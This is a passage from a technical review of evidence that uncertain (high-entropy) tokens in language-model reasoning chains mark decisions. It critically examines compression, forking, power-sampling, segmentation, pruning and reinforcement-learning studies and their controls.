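In the first round, ranking only content tokens raised accuracy by 32 points, and keeping the last half of the chain did almost as well as keeping all of it. The last half contained the correct answer in about 83% of cases, so this result did not show that the end of the reasoning was the most important part. With restatements of the answer removed, keeping the last half did no better than keeping a random block, and the advantage of ranking only content tokens shrank to 4 points.

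No token-scoring rule beat the random unbroken block in the second round, but the block has the advantage of reading as continuous text, while a scoring rule leaves disconnected words. Scattered tokens are therefore a fairer comparison for deciding whether a rule finds useful tokens. The content rule did no better than scattered tokens at half length, but it beat them by 2 to 14 points in the other four tests. The largest gain came when the distilled model kept three quarters of each chain, where the content rule scored 35.3%, scattered tokens 21.5% and the rule for all tokens 10.6%.

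So separating scaffold from content helps a rule avoid using its budget on connectives and punctuation, at least when the budget is generous. But it doesn't make uncertain tokens a good summary of the reasoning. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* similarly found that entropy did no better than random pruning after controlling for formatting and numbers.

The second round has its own inaccuracies. If the answer is 15, deleting every "15" can also remove a number needed in the working, and it can miss a paraphrase of the answer. Compression also tests which words the model needs when it reads a finished chain, not where a different word would have changed the reasoning that followed.

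### What if the connective is the fork?

The choice between connectives can be a decision about content. A model that writes "But" may go on to find its mistake, whereas one that writes "So" may accept the wrong answer. Content entropy misses this decision because it excludes connectives as mere wording.

Suppose a model has calculated 12 dumplings and is equally likely to write "So" or "But" next. It always repeats 12 after "So", and always accounts for Ana and writes 15 after "But". Content entropy flags neither position, because the model can't write a content token at the first and has no uncertainty left at the second. Yet the answer is equally likely to be 12 or 15, and all 0.69 nats of that uncertainty come from the choice of connective.

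Papamichalis and Ruane prove a general result that includes this case. Let $Z$ be a model's text with every scaffold token replaced by the same blank. The entropy of $Z$ over all the texts that the model might write is

$$H(Z) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[H_b(s_t) + (1-s_t)\,H_{C,t}\right] + \Lambda$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible texts and $\Lambda$, which they call leakage, is the information that passes from the identity of the scaffold tokens into what follows. Leakage is 0 if the connectives are interchangeable. It can't exceed the sum of the average values of $s_t H_{S,t}$, and in the "So" or "But" example it equals that limit.

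They cannot estimate $\Lambda$ for a real model, but they measured how much a scaffold token affects what comes directly after it. They substituted other scaffold tokens at a position, let the model continue to its first content token, and compared the results. In the distilled model, the scaffold token carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content token, more than a fair coin toss provides, so connectives in this model are not interchangeable.

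But the figure can't describe an average scaffold token, because it exceeds such a token's entropy. The averages in the audit imply an entropy among scaffold tokens of about 0.35 nats when the distilled model writes one in its own GSM8K solutions, and only about 0.72 nats when it reads reference solutions. Either the measured positions offered an unusually wide choice of connectives, or the estimate is too high, as mutual information estimates from small samples often are.

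Some of the information may also come from grammar. "Let" and "looking" are on the scaffold list, while "me" and "at" count as content. A model will often follow "let" with "me" and "looking" with "at", which makes the first content token easier to predict without changing the reasoning. The measure can also miss real forks. If "So" and "But" both lead to "the" and the sentences diverge only later, the information about the first content token is 0. Measuring how often connectives decide the answer would require following each continuation to the end.

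Papamichalis and Ruane also tested whether rewarding content entropy during reinforcement learning helps a model find more solutions. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters three times with a bonus for content entropy, three times with a bonus for total entropy and three times with no entropy bonus. Given eight attempts per problem, the model solved 38% of problems at least once with the content bonus, 43% with the total bonus and 40% with no bonus. These differences were within the variation between runs. Only about one attempt in ten succeeded, so many groups of attempts contained no success to learn from, and a real benefit might not have shown up.

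### Names and synonyms are still content

The audit covers models with at most 3 billion parameters and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. Larger reasoning models may use connectives differently, and text outside mathematics may have a different mix of words predicted with low confidence.

In the audit, "content" also means only that a token isn't on the list. When a model chooses among fifty equally likely names for a shopkeeper, $s$ is close to 0, so content entropy is the same 3.91 nats as total entropy. The content term also includes the choice between "company" and "company's", and between two words for a bath. Content entropy therefore removes one source of uncertainty about wording but leaves most of the others.

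The equation also works with more than two groups, so names could have their own group, or words like "Wait" could be separated from line breaks. But any such grouping sorts tokens by what they are and ignores where they appear, which affects whether a choice matters. In the dumpling problem, the choice of "5" matters when the model counts the people but not when it begins the product, since 5 × 3 and 3 × 5 are equal.

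## Does the success of methods built on uncertain tokens support the claim?

Most methods don't try to separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about content, because doing so takes a lot of work. They treat every uncertain token as a possible decision, then branch from it, rewrite the text around it, cut a solution there or train on it. Many of these methods raise accuracy or reduce the number of tokens the model needs, and researchers often take this as a sign that the uncertain tokens were decisions.

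Two attempts to shorten chains of thought show why that inference is risky. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* contrasts them. Li, Zhong and colleagues ranked reasoning steps by entropy and removed up to 80% of the low-entropy steps without losing accuracy. Huang and colleagues (2026) removed high-entropy tokens instead, and accuracy improved. The two methods kept opposite parts of the chain and both succeeded, so a method's success doesn't prove that the parts it kept were the important ones.

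### What a working method has to beat

A method's success supports the claim only if the method would have done worse at other positions. The obvious control is to run it at the same number of random positions. AdaptiveStep's reward models, for example, scored solutions about as well at random positions as at uncertain ones.

When a method that intervenes at uncertain tokens clearly beats one that intervenes at random tokens, this shows that decisions are more common among uncertain tokens than elsewhere, but not that most uncertain tokens are decisions. Suppose a chain of 1,000 tokens contains ten decisions, and eight of them are among the 200 most uncertain tokens. A method that intervenes at those 200 tokens reaches eight decisions, while one that intervenes at 200 random tokens reaches two on average. The first method should do better, even though 96% of its interventions are at tokens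 that aren't decisions.

The two versions also need to use the same amount of computation, because a vote among extra attempts can raise accuracy wherever those attempts start, as it did in Mallappa's experiment.

A third comparison is with a simple rule that ignores probabilities, such as cutting the text at paragraph breaks. Models are often unsure of the first word of a paragraph, so a method that selects uncertain tokens will select many paragraph openings. If this rule works equally well, the method may work because of the text's layout.

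A method may also do better at uncertain positions simply because it wastes less computation there, as with AdaptiveStep's guided decoding. Resampling a nearly certain token almost always gives the same token again. Comparing uncertain positions with random ones cannot rule out this explanation.

### Branching from a single position

Al-Khalili and colleagues propose Fork-Think to reduce the computation that voting requires. In ordinary voting, a model writes 32 complete solutions and the most common answer wins. Fork-Think has the model write the first 2,048 tokens of one solution by greedy decoding, scores the model's confidence at every position, and selects one position as the fork. The model then writes 32 continuations from just before the fork, at a temperature of 0.7 or 0.8, and the most common answer again wins.

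The Fork-Think experiments tested three reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Fork-Think used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than ordinary voting. Its accuracy was higher in five of the nine comparisons, equal in one and lower in three, with differences from −4.8 to +4.0 points.

Qwen3-8B had the largest saving, 6.0 million tokens over the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and less than a third of it can come from the 32 continuations sharing a beginning. The model writes the 2,048-token beginning once, and each continuation reuses at most 2,048 tokens, so sharing saves at most 31 × 2,048 tokens per problem, or 1.9 million in total. The solutions must also have been shorter overall than those the model wrote from scratch, by about 4,000 tokens each on average.

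Al-Khalili and colleagues don't explain why. Greedy decoding may produce more direct openings than sampling, and the prompt for the shared beginning differs slightly from the one for complete solutions. Either way, the comparison changes both how a solution begins and where sampling starts. Forking the same greedy beginning at random positions would isolate the effect of position, but they didn't run that control.

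### The most confident token or the least?

Fork-Think did compare opposite ends of its confidence scale, and the results raise a more basic doubt about whether the method forks at uncertain tokens. Its stated rule is to fork where the average log-probability of the ten most likely tokens is lowest. The printed formula lacks a minus sign, so taken literally, this rule selects the position where the model is most certain.

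The actual code might do something else. Their third version is a useful check because it forks where entropy is highest, so it clearly selects the most uncertain positions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with millions of tokens in brackets.

| Problems and model | Lowest average (Fork-Think) | Highest average | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen3 | 81.80 (14.23) | 81.11 (17.89) | 84.44 (18.77) |
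| AIME 2024, DeepSeek | 86.0 (20.14) | 86.0 (21.13) | 86.0 (21.11) |
| AIME 2024, Phi | 77.33 (11.38) | 67.78 (11.54) | 74.44 (11.61) |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3 | 75.60 (15.96) | 75.66 (20.77) | 74.44 (21.47) |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek | 82.41 (21.92) | 80.00 (22.99) | 80.0 (23.22) |
| AIME 2025, Phi | 66.67 (12.87) | 65.56 (12.59) | 65.56 (12.91) |

If Fork-Think forked at uncertain positions, it should use about as many tokens as the entropy version. But in five of the six rows, the entropy version's token use is closer to that of the opposite rule, which forks at the highest average, than to Fork-Think's. This suggests that the code follows the printed formula and that Fork-Think forks where the model is most confident.

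The selected tokens support the same conclusion. The ten most common forking tokens were short pieces of mathematics such as "=", "+", "b" and "5", whereas connectives stand out among the most uncertain words in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. Al-Khalili and colleagues argue, correctly, that a choice of sign or operator can determine whether a solution stays correct. They also report that 83% of the forks on AIME 2024 came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one, but they don't report what share of all tokens did.

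The results don't show that forking at uncertain positions works better, whether Fork-Think's code selects those positions or the most confident one. If it selects uncertain positions, forking at the most confident position instead changed accuracy by about one point or less in four of the six rows. If it selects the most confident position, it did at least as well as forking at uncertain positions in most rows. The largest gap, 9.6 points for Phi on AIME 2024, is about three of the 30 problems.

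Forking at a confident token can work because the continuations don't have to differ at the fork. Nearly all 32 begin with the same token and diverge later, where the model is less confident. The method generates their shared beginning only once, and the later differences provide the variety needed for a useful vote.

Al-Khalili and colleagues also conclude that later forks can lead to much better solutions, because accuracy was higher on problems where the fork came later in the shared beginning. But in their main experiments they forked each problem only once, so the early and late forks come from different problems, and those with late forks may just have been easier. Forking each problem at several positions would allow early and late forks to be compared on the same problems.

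### Rewriting around uncertain tokens

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a much better control in *Sample Where You Struggle*. They start from power sampling, a way to get better solutions from a model without training it. The procedure aims to sample a text with probability proportional to its ordinary probability raised to a power, here the fourth, so a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

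This isn't the same as lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model begins with "So" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and with "But" 40% of the time, always followed by the same continuation. At a temperature of 0.25, it begins with "So" 84% of the time. Power sampling compares whole texts, each with a probability of 0.06 after "So" and 0.4 after "But", and begins with "But" more than 99% of the time. (The ten continuations after "So" might be ten wordings of the same argument, in which case power sampling penalises variety of wording.)

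Nobody can list every possible text, so the procedure improves one text by trial and error. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. The procedure then picks a position, has the model rewrite the text from there to the end of the block, and accepts or rejects the rewrite by a rule that favours more probable texts. After ten such steps, the model writes the next block. The original version of the procedure picks positions at random from everything written so far, so it often rewrites long stretches.

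Guo and colleagues change this in three ways. They skip blocks where no token's entropy exceeds a threshold. In the remaining blocks, they favour starting positions at or just before high-entropy tokens. They also have the model write five candidates at each step instead of one. A local version of the method rewrites only the current block, while a global version can return to earlier ones.

Guo and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter maths model from Alibaba at four thresholds. Their best single runs across the four thresholds scored 75.8% on MATH500, 62.2% on a set of programming problems and 42.4% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with published scores of 74.8%, 57.3% and 38.9% for original power sampling. When they repeated each setting eight times, the improvement on MATH500 was 0.9 to 2.5 points at the thresholds they recommend, and the improvements on the other two sets were too small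 to distinguish from chance. The local version was up to 12.6 times as fast as the original.

As a control, they kept the skipping and the five candidates but picked starting positions at random within each block. The table gives average accuracy on MATH500 over eight runs of the local version.

| Entropy threshold (nats) | Start near uncertain tokens (%) | Start at random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
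| 0.2 | 73.8 | 72.1 |
| 0.4 | 73.0 | 70.9 |
| 0.8 | 69.8 | 70.7 |

At the first three thresholds, starting near uncertain tokens solves six to ten more of the 500 problems, a gain of 1.2 to 2.1 points. The differences are more than twice their standard errors, so they are probably real. The version that used entropy had slightly more computation, taking 12% to 17% longer. In a related test, more steps barely raised accuracy, so the extra time probably explains little of the gap.

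This is better evidence for uncertain positions than anything in Fork-Think. Still, Guo and colleagues overstate the result when they say the control validates that the selected positions are "the answer-changing ones". The control compares average accuracy under two ways of choosing positions, and doesn't record which rewrites changed an answer. It also doesn't include a simple rule for comparison, such as starting rewrites at the beginning of a sentence.

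The two versions also behave similarly. If a random start falls in the middle of a confident stretch, the model will almost always write the same tokens again until it reaches the next uncertain one, where the text can change. A random start therefore also resamples uncertain tokens, unless the rest of the block contains none. The versions differ mainly in which uncertain tokens they tend to reach first and in how many of their steps merely reproduce the old text. Avoiding these wasted steps could account for a gain of one or two points.

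Another of their tests fits this explanation. Accuracy was 73.9% when every start was at an uncertain token, 73.9% when starts could be up to four tokens earlier, and 73.8% when they could be up to eight tokens earlier. The model presumably reproduced the confident tokens in between.

Uncertain starts alone also weren't enough to improve on the original procedure. With one candidate per step instead of five, the local version scored between 70.4% and 71.6%, slightly below the 72.1% that Guo and colleagues measured for original power sampling. (The original procedure can also revise earlier blocks, so it has an advantage here.)

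Results at the highest threshold, 0.8 nats, are harder to interpret. The procedure skipped about three quarters of the blocks, compared with about a quarter at 0.4 nats, and accuracy fell below that of the original procedure. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to skipping high-entropy blocks, but skipping so many blocks also left far fewer chances to correct anything. The comparison lacks a control that skips the same number of blocks at random, which would help separate these explanations.

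On GPQA, they emphasise that uncertain positions beat random ones by 5.1 points at a threshold of 0.2, but that figure comes from a single run. At a threshold of 0.1, random positions led by 3.0 points, and the original procedure's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.1 points between runs. So only the MATH500 results show a dependable advantage for uncertain positions.

Guo and colleagues limit the claim to reasoning tasks. They say the case for their method may be weaker in dialogue and other open-ended text, where high entropy often reflects freedom of style rather than a decision. But mathematical solutions also contain much ordinary prose, and the control doesn't show how many of the uncertain tokens in them concern style.

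### Where should a solution be cut?

AdaptiveStep cut solutions at low-confidence tokens to train a reward model. Song and colleagues count the pieces of a solution to discourage a model from overthinking. During reinforcement learning, an attempt loses some reward if it has more pieces than the other attempts at the same problem. Short pieces reduce the reward more than long ones, because failed solutions tended to contain many short pieces.

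By default, they cut at words from a list they collected from typical solutions. In an alternative version, they smooth the token log-probabilities and cut at low points in the resulting curve. They warn that the log-probability can also be low when a model writes digits or single characters, where no new step begins, so they keep only low points that fall below a threshold and pass a check on token length. So even in this version, they don't rely on confidence alone to find the boundaries of steps.

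Training with confidence cuts gave an accuracy of 64.91% with an average of 3,415 tokens per solution, and training with keyword cuts gave 64.72% with 3,477 tokens. Song and colleagues say this confirms that the confidence-based design is effective. Their test consists of 1,080 answers, so the difference is two correct answers, 701 versus 699. The two methods also differed by two correct answers under a second training algorithm.

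Training with no penalty gave 700 correct answers and 3,513 tokens per solution. The three runs therefore differ mainly in length, and that difference may not come only from where the cuts were placed. Song and colleagues gave the penalty half as much weight with confidence cuts as with keyword cuts, and reported results from the most accurate point in each run. They didn't test random cuts or paragraph breaks. Since the penalty depends on the number and length of the pieces in a solution, a set of cuts could work well even if none of them fell at a decision. The results suggest that confidence can replace a list of keywords for placing the cuts.

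*Believe Your Model* includes a wider comparison. Its method checks a model's average confidence after every step and, if confidence has dropped well below its recent level, inserts a phrase that prompts the model to reflect. The study tested several rules for where a step ends, using one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and averaging its accuracy over five sets of maths and science problems.

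| Where a step ends | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Paragraph break | 67.06 |
| Line break | 65.95 |
| High-entropy token, after at least 200 tokens | 63.06 |
| Every 256 tokens | 62.97 |
| Every 512 tokens | 62.71 |
| Every 1,024 tokens | 64.99 |
| Every 2,048 tokens | 62.70 |

The high-entropy rule requires each step to have at least 200 tokens because the steps were otherwise too short. It uses the 0.672 threshold from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. If about one token in five exceeded that threshold here too, the first high-entropy token after the minimum usually came within about five tokens. The rule would then be nearly the same as a fixed window of about 205 tokens, which would explain why it did almost exactly as well as a window of 256.

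Cutting at paragraph breaks scored four points higher than cutting at high-entropy tokens, and science questions account for most of that lead. On one of the maths competitions, the two rules differed by only 0.3 points. Results for fixed windows were also uneven, with 1,024 tokens scoring over two points higher than either 512 or 2,048. Different cuts also trigger different numbers of reflections, so the scores don't depend only on how well each rule divides the reasoning. But the table does include paragraph breaks, the simple rule that the other studies leave out, and they scored higher than high-entropy tokens on all five sets of problems.

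*TRACES*, which labels each step of a solution by its role, also splits the text at paragraph breaks, without using the model's confidence. It notes that the definition of a reasoning step varies with the model, the problem and the aim of the research. A boundary serves a different purpose in a training penalty, a confidence check and a set of labels, so one that suits the first may not suit the others. All three can work even if the boundary isn't a decision point.

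### What a model needs to repeat its answer

Pruning methods assume that some parts of a chain are dispensable and use entropy to find them. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* tested this with six open models from three families, on maths competitions, logic puzzles and science questions. Each model wrote eight chains per question. The researchers kept between 1% and 90% of a chain, with the kept pieces in their original order, and made the model answer without further reasoning.

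They first ranked whole sentences by average token entropy and kept or removed them in that order. They then plotted the share of the full chain's accuracy that remained against the share of the chain they kept, and measured the area under the curve. An area near 1 means that most of the accuracy remained even when they kept little of the chain. The table gives this area for sentences kept at random, and the change when they kept the lowest-entropy or highest-entropy sentences first.

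| Model | AIME 2025: random | Lowest | Highest | Logic puzzles: random | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.930 | −0.001 | −0.080 | 0.950 | −0.045 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.932 | +0.011 | −0.064 | 0.951 | −0.043 | −0.001 |
| Gemma 4, smaller | 0.777 | −0.001 | −0.082 | 0.936 | −0.016 | −0.018 |
| Gemma 4, larger | 0.914 | −0.124 | −0.056 | 0.973 | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.872 | −0.129 | −0.060 | 0.876 | −0.026 | −0.052 |
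| gpt-oss-120b | 0.832 | −0.023 | −0.082 | 0.888 | +0.016 | −0.027 |

Keeping the most uncertain sentences did worse than keeping random ones in all twelve comparisons, although several gaps were tiny. Keeping the most confident sentences did worse than random selection in ten of them. According to the study, neither rule significantly outperformed random selection in any setting. Pruning sometimes raised accuracy, but random pruning could do the same.

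Randomly chosen sentences may preserve so much because chains are repetitive. *TRACES* made three models answer after every step and found that, in successful solutions, they could give the right answer after about a third of the steps on average. Much of the rest was checking and restating, so a random selection of sentences will often include some version of the result. Papamichalis and Ruane's compression tests showed how much a restated answer can inflate such scores.

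The result was different for single tokens. In mathematics, keeping the lowest-entropy tokens beat keeping random ones over most of the range, but this advantage disappeared on the other tasks. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* attributes the advantage in mathematics to digits, which had unusually low entropy in the mathematical chains. If this explanation is right, keeping low-entropy tokens other than digits should give no advantage, and keeping only the digits should work about as well as keeping all the low-entropy tokens.

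The first prediction held, but the digits alone also did badly. According to the study, a string of bare numbers gives a model too little context to interpret them, so the researchers added activation patching. They ran the model over the full chain, saved its activations at every token, and restored the saved activations at the tokens they kept. A "5" from the dumpling problem would then carry information from the sentence around it, such as the fact that it counts people.

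With patching, number tokens did better than low-entropy tokens as a whole, and 10% to 20% of a chain recovered almost all of the original accuracy on AIME 2025. Low-entropy tokens without the digits did worse than random ones on MATH-500. On the science questions, every rule did about as well as random selection. The advantage of low-entropy tokens in mathematics therefore seems to come from the numbers among them.

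The study suggests that digits have low entropy because the model has only ten to choose from. That can't be the whole reason, since ten equally likely digits have an entropy of 2.30 nats, more than three times the 0.672 threshold. Digits must also be easy to predict, as they are when a model copies a number or does a simple sum. This fits Song and colleagues' warning about uncertain digits if most digits in a chain are predictable and a few are not.

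The study also concludes that a chain's information is spread throughout it, not concentrated in a few tokens that a simple rule could find. The results for science questions support this better than those for mathematical questions, because the simple rule of keeping the numbers worked on the mathematical ones.

None of this directly tests whether uncertain tokens are decisions. A pruning test measures which tokens a model must read to repeat an answer that the chain has already reached. In the dumpling solution, writing "But" instead of "So" led the model to count Ana and write 15. Once "15" is in the text, a model can give the right answer without reading "But", so a pruning test would make that decision look dispensable. It would make "15" look essential, although the model was already certain of "15" when it wrote it.

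Uncertain tokens could therefore do badly in every pruning test and still be the places where solutions diverge. They could also do well without being decisions, for example if they were numbers that the model needed in its context. For all six models, the random controls in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* count against a different claim, that high entropy shows where the content of a chain is.

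### Training changes the near ties

The evidence from training is mixed for another reason. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that training on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens helped their largest model. But Li, Wu and colleagues found that a random fifth worked almost as well for a smaller model.

Akgül and colleagues instead looked for the tokens that training had changed. They describe reinforcement learning as sparse policy selection, meaning that it mostly changes which plausible token a model prefers at a small number of positions. Their main evidence is the swapping test, in which the trained model's choices at those positions were enough to reproduce its accuracy.

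Part of that result is guaranteed by the setup. If both models always wrote their top choice, correcting every disagreement would reproduce the trained model's text, and therefore its accuracy. The informative part is that the disagreements are sparse.

It is also unsurprising if training changes the model's preferred token where the original model was uncertain. If training raises one token's raw score by 0.5 relative to its closest rival, the token overtakes the rival only if the rival was less than $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times as probable. Where the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the next has 0.01, the second token's score would have to rise by $\ln 99$, or 4.6. A modest change in scores can therefore reverse the model's preference only where two tokens are nearly tied, and such positions have high entropy. This would be true even if training had only changed the model's style, such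 as by teaching it to write "Thus" instead of "So".

Akgül and colleagues' control with random plausible tokens shows that the trained model's choices are better than arbitrary ones, but not how many of the disagreements contribute to the improvement. To find out, one could swap in the trained model's choice at one disagreement at a time and sample continuations from both tokens. The swaps that changed the chance of success would be decisions as judged by outcome, and the rest would be stylistic side effects of training.
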